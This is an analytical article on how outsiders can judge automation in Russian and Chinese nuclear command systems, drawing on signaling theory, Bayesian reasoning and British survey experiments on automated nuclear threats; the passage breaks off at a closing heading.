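# Deliberate nuclear signaling and secrecy as evidence about automated nuclear command in Russia and China

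## What is automated in nuclear command, and why outsiders rely on what states choose to say

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, computers and communication links that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order to its weapons. Machines have done part of this work since the Cold War. How much of it they do today in Russia and China matters because a computer error at the wrong point could help to start a nuclear war. Outsiders have little evidence beyond what the two governments choose to say. Russian officials advertise weapons and command systems that sound like doomsday machines, while Chinese officials say almost nothing about how China would order a launch. Both states rely on their nuclear weapons for deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate, and whether the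 threat works depends on what the other side believes.

Any NC3 system has to meet two conflicting demands. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the American version as the "always/never" requirement: operators must always be able to carry out the president's order to launch, whatever the damage around them, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. Automation helps with "always". An enemy might attempt a decapitation strike, killing the leadership or cutting its links before it can order retaliation, and equipment that can pass on an order without the usual chain of people makes such an attack less tempting. But the same equipment makes "never" harder to guarantee. The United States had such a device, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which dates from 1961 and would have broadcast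 launch codes from a missile if the leadership could no longer transmit them.

### The chain and its links

NC3 can be divided into five steps: detecting, assessing, deciding, sending the order, and launching. Engineers can automate any one of these steps and leave the ones before and after it to people.

Detection is already mostly mechanical, because only infrared satellites and large radars can detect a missile thousands of kilometers away. The degree of automation in assessment varies more. Leonid Ryabikhin, a Russian arms-control researcher who once served in the Soviet air force, writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) that the designers of the Soviet warning system wanted "maximum automation" in how it produced its messages. He says they planned a visual channel so that operators could look at the satellite picture, but later removed it. They argued that highly qualified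 people write the algorithm and test it repeatedly in advance, whereas an operator has less training and may be upset at the time. In the arrangement he describes, the computer sets the threat level, and the operator can separately report that a warning has gone out and argue for blocking it.

That is a good deal of automation, at a link that few people have in mind when they talk about doomsday machines. A silo missile that fires on receiving a radio signal is also automated, at the opposite end of the chain. Nobody can tell from either example who makes the decision in between. The question "how automated is Russian nuclear command?" therefore has at least five answers, and people easily mistake a true statement about one link for a statement about the whole chain.

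### The Soviet and Russian retaliation sequence

Pavel Podvig, who runs an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces, has published the fullest recent reconstruction of how Soviet retaliation would have worked. As Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains, the designers were dealing with a problem of geography. The Soviet Union had no radars far forward of its borders, and its leaders could not count on enough time to make a decision before the first warheads landed. The procedure therefore let them put off the irreversible step until they had proof of an attack. It goes roughly like this:

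1. Warning (machines, then officers). Satellites and radars register missile launches, and the system grades the alarm, for example as "a single target" or "a massive launch". Duty officers at successive command centers check it, although the gravest alarms may go to the top automatically, with the human evaluation following behind.
2. Preliminary command (people). The duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call, which probably has to include the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they use their portable terminals, the "nuclear briefcases", to send the preliminary command. In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order, and this command makes it able to. It launches nothing by itself, so the threshold for giving it is not especially high.
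3. Confirmation (sensors, then people). The General Staff waits for proof, normally nuclear explosions on national territory. Leaders who are still alive and in contact then decide whether to order a launch. They can decline, and Podvig suggests that Soviet leaders might have let even a single detonation pass as an accident.
4. Loss of contact (machines). If the leadership is dead or cut off, a reserve command post can act in its place under certain conditions. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, lists three. The leader must have authorized this kind of strike beforehand, probably together with the preliminary command. The equipment must confirm that contact with him has gone. And seismic and other detectors must have recorded nuclear explosions inside the country.
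5. Decision at the reserve command post (people, as far as the evidence goes). The post can now issue a launch order with codes of its own. How much freedom its crew has to hold back is, in Podvig's word, "unknown".
6. Command missiles (machines, after someone has given the order to fire them). These are rockets that carry radio transmitters. They fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and the codes for 20 to 50 minutes.
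7. Launch (machines, for missiles in silos). The silo missiles that have survived the attack fire without their crews. In later versions of the system, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers can also receive the signal.

Perimeter, strictly speaking, is the backup system that sends the launch order by rocket. *Is the Dead Hand back* (Podvig, 2026) treats it as one of many channels for delivering that order, and the bunkers and aircraft that serve as reserve command posts as another part of the arrangement. The popular Western name "Dead Hand" covers Perimeter and everything else that lets retaliation go ahead after the leadership is killed. Someone who says "the Dead Hand is automatic" might therefore mean that silo missiles can fire without crews, which all these accounts accept, or that no human decides to retaliate, which is a much larger claim.

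An endnote to the 2001 chapter says there is "almost no information" about the Russian command system, and that the description relies on a few open publications, above all a 1995 book by the American scholar Bruce Blair. The chapter named launch on warning, which means firing on sensor data before any enemy warhead has landed, as the main Soviet option. But by 2025 Podvig was writing that Soviet planners had considered launch on warning and rejected it in favor of riding out the attack, then moved in the 1980s toward launching while the attack was still under way. He believes that Russia has kept the basic procedure, because the considerations that led the Soviet Union to adopt it haven't changed. That is a sensible inference, but no outsider has seen the current procedure.

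### Automated and automatic mode

Russian specialists distinguish between "automated" and "automatic", which English speakers often use interchangeably. In automated mode, machines collect and pass on information, but a person takes the final step. In automatic mode, a person switches the system on, and it then proceeds without further human decision if set conditions are met. Victor Khalin, a retired major-general who took part in upgrading the mountain command post at Kosvinsky Kamen after 2005, has written that the post can work "both in automated and in automatic mode". Whether Perimeter itself can run automatically is disputed.

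Replacing the human operator at a reserve command post with an automatic system may make less difference than it sounds. Podvig imagines an operator deep inside a mountain who turns a key when a red light comes on, and asks whether it matters if the signal goes straight to the key circuit instead. He worries more about the assessment of early-warning data and the issuing of the preliminary command, where machines already do much of the work and people may also come to act automatically.

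Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs an American case that gives this worry some substance. On June 3, 1980, a display at the headquarters of the US bomber force showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. The headquarters sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Operators could see direct satellite and radar data that showed no attack, yet they took 33 minutes to close the incident. A 47-cent computer chip had caused the false alarm by inserting the digit 2 into messages at random. Podvig concluded that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything".

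He also records cases on the other side. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centers of the Soviet rocket forces. One division obeyed, and the rest recognized the order as an error. In September 1983 the computers of the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He reasoned that a real attack wouldn't consist of a handful of missiles, and he knew that the system was new and unreliable, which was not information the signal contained. A human step seems to add safety when the person knows something that the machine does not and feels free to act on it. It adds rather little when the person is working through a checklist, though the label "automated" fits both situations.

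### Rules and machine learning

The word "AI" adds to the confusion because it covers different kinds of program. In a background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh (2024) distinguishes two main ways of building AI systems. A rule-based program follows instructions written by its developers, while a machine-learning program finds statistical patterns in large sets of data and applies them to new cases. Soviet and American nuclear command used rule-based programs during the Cold War, and missile warning still relies on them. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, add that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow and verify.

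Rule-based and machine-learning systems fail differently. Rule-based systems fail in situations their designers did not foresee. The commission that investigated Petrov's false alarm reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting. A machine-learning system for missile warning would have a problem with its training data. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the data would have to be simulated, since no large record of real nuclear attacks exists.

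Specialists disagree about which of these count as AI. SIPRI and Mishra and Reiner include rule-based programs. Horowitz uses the term more narrowly in this context and writes that the Soviet satellite warning system and Perimeter "did not involve AI". He also notes that people tend to reserve the word for whatever computers cannot do yet. This difference in vocabulary affects how the evidence should be read. Ryabikhin reports "unconfirmed information" that artificial intelligence software is central to Perimeter, after warning that what people know of the system "derives from rumors". Even if the rumor were accurate, the software could be a table of rules from the 1980s, while a reader in 2026 will picture something much closer to a modern language model.

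Automatic mode needs no AI in either sense, because a simple circuit that checks the conditions at the reserve command post would be enough. Even a sophisticated learning system might only advise an officer who is free to ignore it.

### China's command system

Outsiders know only the outline of China's nuclear command system. Cunningham (2023), in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, describes strict central control, under which the Politburo Standing Committee, the top body of the Communist Party, and the Central Military Commission must both agree before nuclear forces go on alert or launch. For most of the past three decades China had only 200 to 300 warheads and stored them in a central depot away from the missiles, so an automatic trigger would have had very little to launch. SIPRI now puts the arsenal at about 620 warheads, as defence-industry.eu reported, and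 by January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into new silo fields. Ready missiles and better warning sensors would permit a faster response, but Cunningham found that the available evidence did not show whether China's leaders had chosen launch on warning or, if they had, how they were changing launch procedures. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, finds that official texts have offered guiding principles more than operational specifics. A white paper of November 2025 lists "strategic early warning, command and control" among the capabilities China is building but gives little detail on how they work. Most of the available detail comes from secondary sources, such as a report for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, which concludes that launch orders would "most likely" run from the Commission directly to the missile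 units.

### Claims and silences made for effect

The facts that would settle these questions are secret, and the people who know them have an interest in what foreigners believe. For example, Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine says that it may use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data about a massive launch of air and space weapons, which reads like a description of launch on warning. Podvig accepts that the wording indicates this possibility, but adds that Russia may have chosen it to make an attacker less certain, and that it doesn't show launch on warning to be the preferred option. An announcement can also be part of the plan for using a system. When Soviet officials discussed an automatic retaliation mode in the 1980s, one idea was to switch it on during a crisis and tell the adversary so, presumably to discourage a decapitation strike.

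A state's silence is also hard to interpret. The Soviet Union did not try to explain its procedure of delay and confirmation to the United States, although the explanation might have been reassuring. Podvig doubts that the United States would have believed it, given the skepticism that met the Soviet pledge in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first. An American analyst who took the silence as a sign of a hair-trigger system would have been wrong.

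Contamination is the error of treating a statement or silence as a neutral report when a government shaped it to have an effect. An analyst makes this error by reading the 2024 doctrine as a specification of how Russian command computers work, or by taking China's silence about automation as evidence that China has no automation. Avoiding the error does not require assuming that governments lie. A government could have good reason to announce an automatic system whether or not it has a working one.

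## What signaling theory says about claims meant to deter

The idea that a government could gain by announcing an automatic system it does not have goes back to an imaginary device that the American strategist Herman Kahn called a Doomsday Machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). The device would be buried deep underground and connected through a computer to sensors all over the United States. If the sensors registered, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, it would destroy the world. Kahn argued against building one, partly because nobody could control it.

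*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses two reactions from Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* to explain a real military problem. In the film, a rogue American general has already ordered an attack when the Soviet ambassador reveals that his country has a doomsday machine. The American General Turgidson dismisses this as "an obvious commie trick". Dr. Strangelove, the president's adviser, believes the ambassador and asks why nobody told the world, since the whole point is lost "if you keep it a secret".

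In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, Strangelove correctly says that a working doomsday machine can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. But a machine that doesn't exist can deter an enemy who believes it does, so a government has the same reason to announce one whether or not it has built it. General Turgidson disbelieves the Soviet ambassador's claim for this reason.

Automatic retaliation appeals to strategists because an enemy may doubt that human leaders would carry out a threat to retaliate. Once their country has been destroyed, surviving leaders gain nothing by destroying the enemy in return, and retaliating against a limited attack invites a larger one. The economist Thomas Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance," in which a leader who can't credibly promise to start a suicidal war can still take steps that make one more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz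 (2026) extend this idea to automation in *Delegating Destruction*, comparing a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. A government that programs a computer to retaliate commits itself in much the same way, because the computer would retaliate whether or not it made sense to.

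Schwartz and Horowitz add that people would still have to design the system, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it, and that leaders may be reluctant to give up that much control. But their argument requires only that an adversary give the claim some probability above zero, so a government could benefit from a boast that most foreign experts reject. It could even do better by bluffing than by building the system, since a leader with a false reputation for having automated retaliation gets some of the deterrence and can still decide not to retaliate. A bluff may frighten an adversary into acting early, but it avoids the risk of a real system misfiring.

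### Signals, indices and cheap talk

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis, an American scholar of international politics, distinguished signals from indices. As Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* (2000), an actor can produce signals "on the cheap", while observers take indices to be too hard to fake or too deeply part of what the actor is. A Russian general who tells a television audience that retaliation is guaranteed is sending a signal. The way duty crews train when they expect no foreigner to be watching is closer to an index.

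How an observer reads an index depends on the observer's theory about which things go together. Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), cites Jervis's point that people read the same costly behavior differently because they hold different theories. If officers staff a bunker around the clock, one analyst might conclude that people make the launch decision, while another might suppose that the officers are there to maintain the equipment. A government that learns what foreigners treat as an index can also stage it.

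Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that require no sacrifice to make and do not bind the speaker. If foreigners believed every announcement of an automatic launch system, a state without one would announce one too, and foreigners who noticed this would stop learning anything from such announcements. Cheap talk can still be informative. Trager, in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, traces the formal theory to a 1982 paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that communication can be more precise when the speaker and listener have more similar interests. Two nuclear rivals both want to avoid an accidental war, so if one says that tomorrow's missile launch is a test, the other has some reason to believe it. Their interests diverge over claims about how certain retaliation is, because a state that relies on deterrence wants its rival to think retaliation is certain whether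 or not it is.

In practice, listeners discount cheap talk less than this reasoning recommends. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to learn how American leaders judged Soviet intentions under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and how British leaders judged those of Nazi Germany. Political leaders often paid attention to vivid information, above all their own impressions from meeting the other side, even when the other side had given up nothing to produce it. Intelligence agencies gave more weight to counts of weapons. She studied intentions, not command systems, but information about a doomsday machine is extremely vivid, and counting weapons can't show who or what gives the order to fire.

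### Tying hands and sinking costs

When words alone are not credible, a government can try to send a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. A leader sinks costs by spending resources up front, for example by mobilizing troops. A leader ties his hands by arranging to be penalized later if he backs down, typically by making a public commitment that voters or colleagues will punish him for breaking. A leader who ties his hands loses nothing if no challenge comes.

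Fearon modeled each method as a game and found that in equilibrium leaders never bluff with either, meaning they never take on such costs and then fail to respond to a challenge. Tying hands served leaders better on average but created a greater risk of war. Fearon pointed out the puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffs in the model does not seem to work in every real case.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two further kinds of cost: installment costs, which a state commits itself to paying over time, and reducible costs, which it has already paid but can recover by carrying out its threat. For example, building a nuclear base abroad is a sunk cost, and running it creates installment costs. In Quek's experiments, people found a threat with a low cost no more credible than one with no cost, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. The exception was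 reducible costs, where even a low cost made the threat more credible.

An automatic launch system seems to tie a government's hands, but this deters a rival only if the rival can see it, just as throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the other driver sees it happen. A government switches its launch system to automatic inside a bunker, and its rival learns of this only from an announcement, which is cheap talk. The threat of punishment at home doesn't add much credibility either, because the claim would be exposed as false only if a nuclear attack went unanswered, and by then the leader would have more serious concerns than his domestic reputation.

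Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more credible by demonstrating the system. But a demonstration supports only the part of the claim that it demonstrates. If Russia flew one of the command rockets that broadcast launch orders, the flight would be good evidence that the rocket works. The cost of a demonstration helps an observer tell a true claim from a false one only if it is higher for a state making a false one. The flight would cost Russia the same whether an officer or an automated system gives the order to fire the rocket in wartime, so its cost would not show which one does.

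### The case for hiding

Dr. Strangelove's complaint that a secret doomsday machine cannot deter anyone assumes that the machine works just as well after the enemy learns about it. Green and Long point out that this is true of a tank or a missile but not of what they call clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring then revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability. A government with such a capability can reveal it to deter an enemy or hide it for use in war, but doing one tends to undermine the other. It can also announce the capability without explaining how it works, but then the enemy may not believe the claim.

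In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it and when they doubt that the adversary can respond. Their earlier article gives one example of revealing a capability and one of concealing it. In 1983 the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defense communications, to expose Soviet lies about the shooting down of a Korean airliner. The interception was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States also developed a program in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command and control, including that of strategic nuclear forces. It apparently kept the program secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted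 fairly easily.

If that account is right, a state has good reason to guard the workings of its command system, such as the frequencies, the sensors and the conditions under which authority passes to a reserve post. An enemy who knew them could jam the links or try to fool the detectors. The existence of a backup is less sensitive, and the state deters by announcing it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a government need not choose between concealing and revealing, because it can advertise what a weapon does and withhold the technical data. He thinks China does this with its new destroyers, which look like their American counterparts and which foreigners cannot inspect closely in peacetime. A government that applied the same policy to nuclear command would loudly claim that retaliation is guaranteed and say nothing about how the system works. Outside analysts could not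 infer an automatic system from this behavior, because a government without one would behave the same way, since it has no workings to describe.

### When silence counts as a confession

According to a well-known argument called unraveling, a weak state's silence should reveal its weakness. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. In the argument, sellers have goods that range from excellent to worthless, and they can prove their quality for free. The seller with the best goods does so. Buyers then know that the silent sellers have something less than the best and lower their offers, so the second-best seller does better by proving quality too. This continues down the scale until only the worst seller, who has nothing to gain from speaking, stays silent. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has the worst goods.

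A state that doesn't mention automatic retaliation may still have it. Inferring absence from silence requires that proof be available and easy to provide, that every state want to make the same impression, and that providing the proof do no harm. Proof of how a command system works would probably have to include details that help an enemy target or jam it, so a state with an excellent system and a state with a poor one can both prefer to say nothing.

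Unraveling can fail even when proof is easy to provide and reveals nothing that would help an enemy target the weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power deciding whether to attack a small power that may have acquired advanced weapons. Inspectors could easily establish with certainty whether the small power has them, but not whether its leader is "normal" or "crazy", meaning that he might, for example, share the weapons with terrorists. If he reveals his weapons, the big power may conclude that he is crazy and attack for that reason.

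For example, suppose the big power loses 10 units more by attacking an armed opponent than by attacking an unarmed one. Also suppose that if it leaves the weapons in place, it loses 12 units if the leader is crazy and 1 if he is normal, and that it thinks there is a 10% chance he is crazy.

- If it knows that the small power is unarmed, it attacks whenever it has anything at all to gain.
- If it knows that the small power is armed and its view of the leader hasn't changed, leaving the weapons alone costs 2.1 on average, so it attacks only for a gain above 7.9.
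- If the display of weapons convinces it that the leader is crazy, leaving them alone costs 12, which is more than the 10 it would pay for attacking. It now attacks even with nothing else to gain.
- If the small power stays silent and has an even chance of being armed, the big power attacks only for a gain above about 4.

Silence gives an unarmed state some protection that it would lose by telling the truth, and it spares an armed state the suspicion that a display would bring. Baliga and Sjöström call the unarmed state's protection "deterrence by doubt", a phrase from an earlier book. Their examples of ambiguity are Iraq in the late 1990s, which didn't have the weapons, and Israel, which does. The model always has one equilibrium in which the small power never reveals anything and another in which its capabilities always become known, so an analyst can't use it to predict which pattern a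 given state will follow. Ambiguity can also benefit the big power, because a state that must reveal its weakness has more reason to arm, but it means the big power sometimes attacks a state that turns out to have the weapons.

A second adversary can have the same effect. In Hummel's *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (2015), one adversary is inclined to attack if the country is weak, and the other is inclined to attack preemptively if it is building up its strength. Any clear statement about its strength encourages one of them to attack. Ambiguity can then be the country's best policy, depending on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

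Sundquist (2023), in *Chinese Strategic Deterrence Frameworks*, argues that game theory gives states reasons to exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and no compelling reason to understate it. He counts this as one reason to take China's no-first-use pledge seriously. This rule of thumb is useful, but it may not apply to capability, since the small power in Baliga and Sjöström's model has reason to hide weapons it possesses. Automatic retaliation involves both, because it is a capability meant to make up for doubtful willingness. China might want rivals to fear such a system, or it might want to avoid the alarm that news of one would cause. Without knowing which, an analyst can't say what China's silence is meant to achieve.

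### How much a statement should change an estimate

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to put such judgments into numbers. The analyst starts with an estimate of the odds that a claim is true, called the prior odds, and then estimates how likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

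An illustrative example starts with a 20% prior probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a state's command system can run in automatic mode. None of the numbers in the example is an estimate for Russia or China.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public boast | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Confidential document | 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
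| Silence from a habitually secretive state | Same either way | Same either way | 1 | 20% |

In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 20 have automatic operation. Twelve of those 20 boast of having it, as do 40 of the 80 that lack it. Of the 52 boasts, 12, or 23%, are therefore true. Confidential documents describing automatic operation turn up in 8 of the states that have it and 8 of the states that lack it, so half of the documents are accurate. An inaccurate document might, for example, describe a system that a planner proposed but nobody built.

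A boast is weak evidence that a state has an automated nuclear command system, even though states with the system usually boast of it, because states without it do so nearly as often. When analysts disagree about a boast, they are often disagreeing about how frequently states without the system boast. If those states boasted more often than states with the system, perhaps to cover a weakness, a boast would be evidence against the claim.

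Silence leaves the estimate at 20% only if the state would have been silent with or without the system. If states boast 60% of the time when they have the system and 50% of the time when they don't, silence is weak evidence that the system doesn't exist and lowers the estimate to about 17%.

The arithmetic most easily goes wrong when a claim is repeated. Suppose ten officials make the same boast. If each had looked into the matter and decided what to say independently, the analyst could multiply the odds by 1.2 ten times, which would raise the probability from 20% to about 61%. But if one office wrote the line and told all ten to use it, the other nine would have repeated it whether or not it was true. Their statements have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the estimate stays at 23%. Ten newspapers quoting the same speech also add nothing.

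### Liars with something to lose

Some scholars think this view understates how informative threats are. Anne Sartori argued in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that a state caught bluffing loses its reputation for honesty, and so can't get its way by talking in the next dispute. States therefore have a reason to make threats only when they mean them. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes a mechanism that doesn't depend on a reputation for honesty. A threat can damage relations well beyond the issue in dispute, and the other side may respond by realigning its alliances or preparing to strike first. A state that cares little about the issue won't want to risk this, so even a purely verbal threat can show that the speaker cares.

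These arguments suggest that a state without an automatic system is less likely to boast of one than the 50% assumed in the example above. If fear of the consequences cut that chance to 20%, the same boast would raise the estimated probability that the state has such a system from 20% to 43%, and dismissing the boast as propaganda would be a serious mistake.

Whether it does so for claims about automation is less clear. A bluff about sending troops is exposed within weeks, but a government can maintain a false claim of automatic retaliation for decades, because short of a nuclear attack only a defector, a leak or an opened archive will expose it. Trager's mechanism doesn't depend on exposure, but it does require the speaker to value the relations at risk, and it provides evidence mainly of resolve. A leader willing to damage relations could still leave the final launch step to an officer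 rather than a machine. The reputational argument seems to apply best to specific claims that foreigners can test fairly soon, such as a claim that a new missile will enter service next year.

### Four questions to ask of any statement

Each of these arguments is about what changes the likelihood ratio, and together they suggest four questions for a statement about automated nuclear command.

In signaling theory, a claim meant to deter is more credible when making it would hurt a lying state more than a truthful one. Russia could spend a great deal on a parade or a rocket test and still reveal nothing about who makes the launch decision. Letting foreign engineers examine the equipment would be stronger evidence, because a state that lacked the equipment would risk being exposed.

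A confidential document deserves more weight than a boast mainly because of its intended audience. The officers who operate a launch system need accurate instructions, and a manual that misled them might disable the system. No system depends on the accuracy of a speech to foreign journalists. But governments also plant documents, so an analyst who obtains a secret paper should ask who might have wanted it found. Green and Long describe how the United States learned in the 1980s what Soviet spies were looking for, then apparently fed them misleading information about stealth aircraft.

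A speaker who expects a claim to be checked has a reason to make it accurate. Foreign radars and satellites can observe a missile flight, but they can't observe whether a person or a circuit completes the launch signal inside a bunker.

Officials may boast for reasons other than deterrence, such as impressing voters or defending a budget. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can disclose a weapon to make its competitors waste money on defenses against something they only partly understand. Silence also has rival explanations, and the most ordinary is habit. If officials never discuss any part of nuclear command, their failure to mention automation is not evidence of whether they have it.

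## Experiments on how people react to automated nuclear threats

Falsely claiming to have an automatic launch system helps a government only if the claim changes what its rivals do. Schwartz and Horowitz's argument about throwing away the steering wheel predicts that it would, and *Delegating Destruction* reports three survey experiments they ran in the United Kingdom to test this. An earlier version, *Out of the Loop* (2025), also compares automated threats with much vaguer ones.

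### The Estonia scenario

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025 with Russia holding much of the east, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly warns that if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there, Russia will respond immediately with at least one nuclear weapon against military or civilian targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. Schwartz and Horowitz had him threaten "at least one" because few people would believe a threat of all-out attack against countries that could destroy Russia in return.

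The experiments compare two versions of this threat. In the human version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to his military. In the automated version, Putin has also announced that the response would be completely automated, with a computer making the final decision instead of him. Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch a weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. The intelligence agencies confirm this order too, and that the system is turned on.

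The imaginary system in these experiments would use nuclear weapons first, against a conventional defense of Estonia, whereas Perimeter is meant for retaliation. The experiments are therefore about nuclear blackmail. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation might also make ordinary deterrence more credible, but they leave that question to later research.

After reading the scenario, people estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, which measured the threat's credibility. To measure whether the threat worked, they also rated on a seven-point scale how far they would support Britain joining its allies in crossing the line.

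The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 British adults through the online platform Prolific. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 more. For the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who makes the final decision, because the designers of a real system might well include an override. In October 2024 the polling company YouGov put this version to 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because there were so few MPs, each saw both threats, in random order, while each person in the two public studies saw only one.

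### What the public and the MPs answered

In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also made people more reluctant to fight. When a computer controlled the response, 20% strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% when Putin controlled it. Support for crossing it to defend Estonia still ranged from 42% to 47%.

Respondents also thought an accident was more likely under automation, by over 13 points. A government might take that as a reason not to automate its launch system. But fear of an accident also gives the other side a reason to back down, so it may help make the threat effective.

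Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to harm the threatening state in the longer run by making the British see Russia as more dangerous, spend more on defense and become more committed to keeping their own nuclear weapons. They found no significant difference on any of the three. They argue that an explicit nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits, so automation could add little.

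In the second study, automation again made the threat more credible. The effect on willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. Perhaps part of this effect in the first study came from the blunt sentence about a computer making the final decision.

The pattern reversed among the MPs. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, and they did not think an accident significantly more likely under automation. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. That is a net shift of roughly ten people in a sample of 117, and the average on the full seven-point scale moved by only 0.18.

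Oddly, the MPs became more cautious even though they didn't think nuclear war was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. If the second explanation is right, it would hardly matter whether the MPs believed in the automated threat, as long as voters did.

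Learning that a computer was in charge didn't change the MPs' estimate in the Estonia scenario. This is also a little surprising, because elites can respond to information about a threatening state's willingness to act. *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025) reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees that included a scenario of nuclear conflict between India and Pakistan. All the groups found India's threats more credible when they read that the Indian public strongly supported them, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025).

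Each of the three studies found that automation made the threat more believable or made people more willing to give way, but only the first, which used the strongest wording, found both effects. Together they give moderate support to the idea that a state can gain if others think it has automated its launch decision.

### Vague threats and explicit ones

Everyone in these studies read a vaguer threat before reading either explicit one. In it, Putin warned NATO against missile attacks or air operations against his forces and mentioned that Russian radars and satellites could detect either. He did not mention nuclear weapons, although the scenario reminded people that Russia had a large stockpile.

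Explicit threats did much better. In the first public study, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the red line fell from 54% to 45%. The explicit threats also had a cost, because they made people see Russia as more dangerous and favor a large increase in defense spending. The MPs reacted in the same direction but less strongly:

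| MPs' answers | Vague threat | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Reluctance to cross it (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental use | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

For the MPs, most of the gain in credibility came from making the threat explicit, and automation added almost nothing. Automation had some additional effect on willingness to fight, though less than explicitness did.

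This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explicit language. The vague version contained only a public warning, while both explicit versions contained a nuclear threat and the news that intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order. Some of the increase from 35% to 56% may be a response to the confirmation. The vague version also always came first, so people had had longer to think about the crisis when they judged the explicit threats.

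American evidence on vague threats is mixed. Sagan (2000) argued that U.S. hints at a nuclear response to a chemical or biological attack create a "commitment trap", in which the threat is credible because a president who had made it would feel forced to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a later survey experiment on 1,001 Americans that went against this argument. A fictional president warned North Korea not to use chemical weapons, North Korea used them anyway, and in some versions the president then responded with conventional forces only. He lost approval for this if he had explicitly threatened to use the nuclear arsenal, but not if he had said only that all military options were on the table.

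That fits the British finding that explicit threats carry more weight. In a smaller follow-up, however, 151 people thought nuclear use about equally likely after the vague threat and the explicit one. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference. The vague threat was also less vague than Putin's in the Estonia scenario, and these respondents were judging their own president. But without confirmation from intelligence agencies, making a nuclear threat explicit may add less to its credibility than the British results suggest.

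### Nobody had to decide whether the system existed

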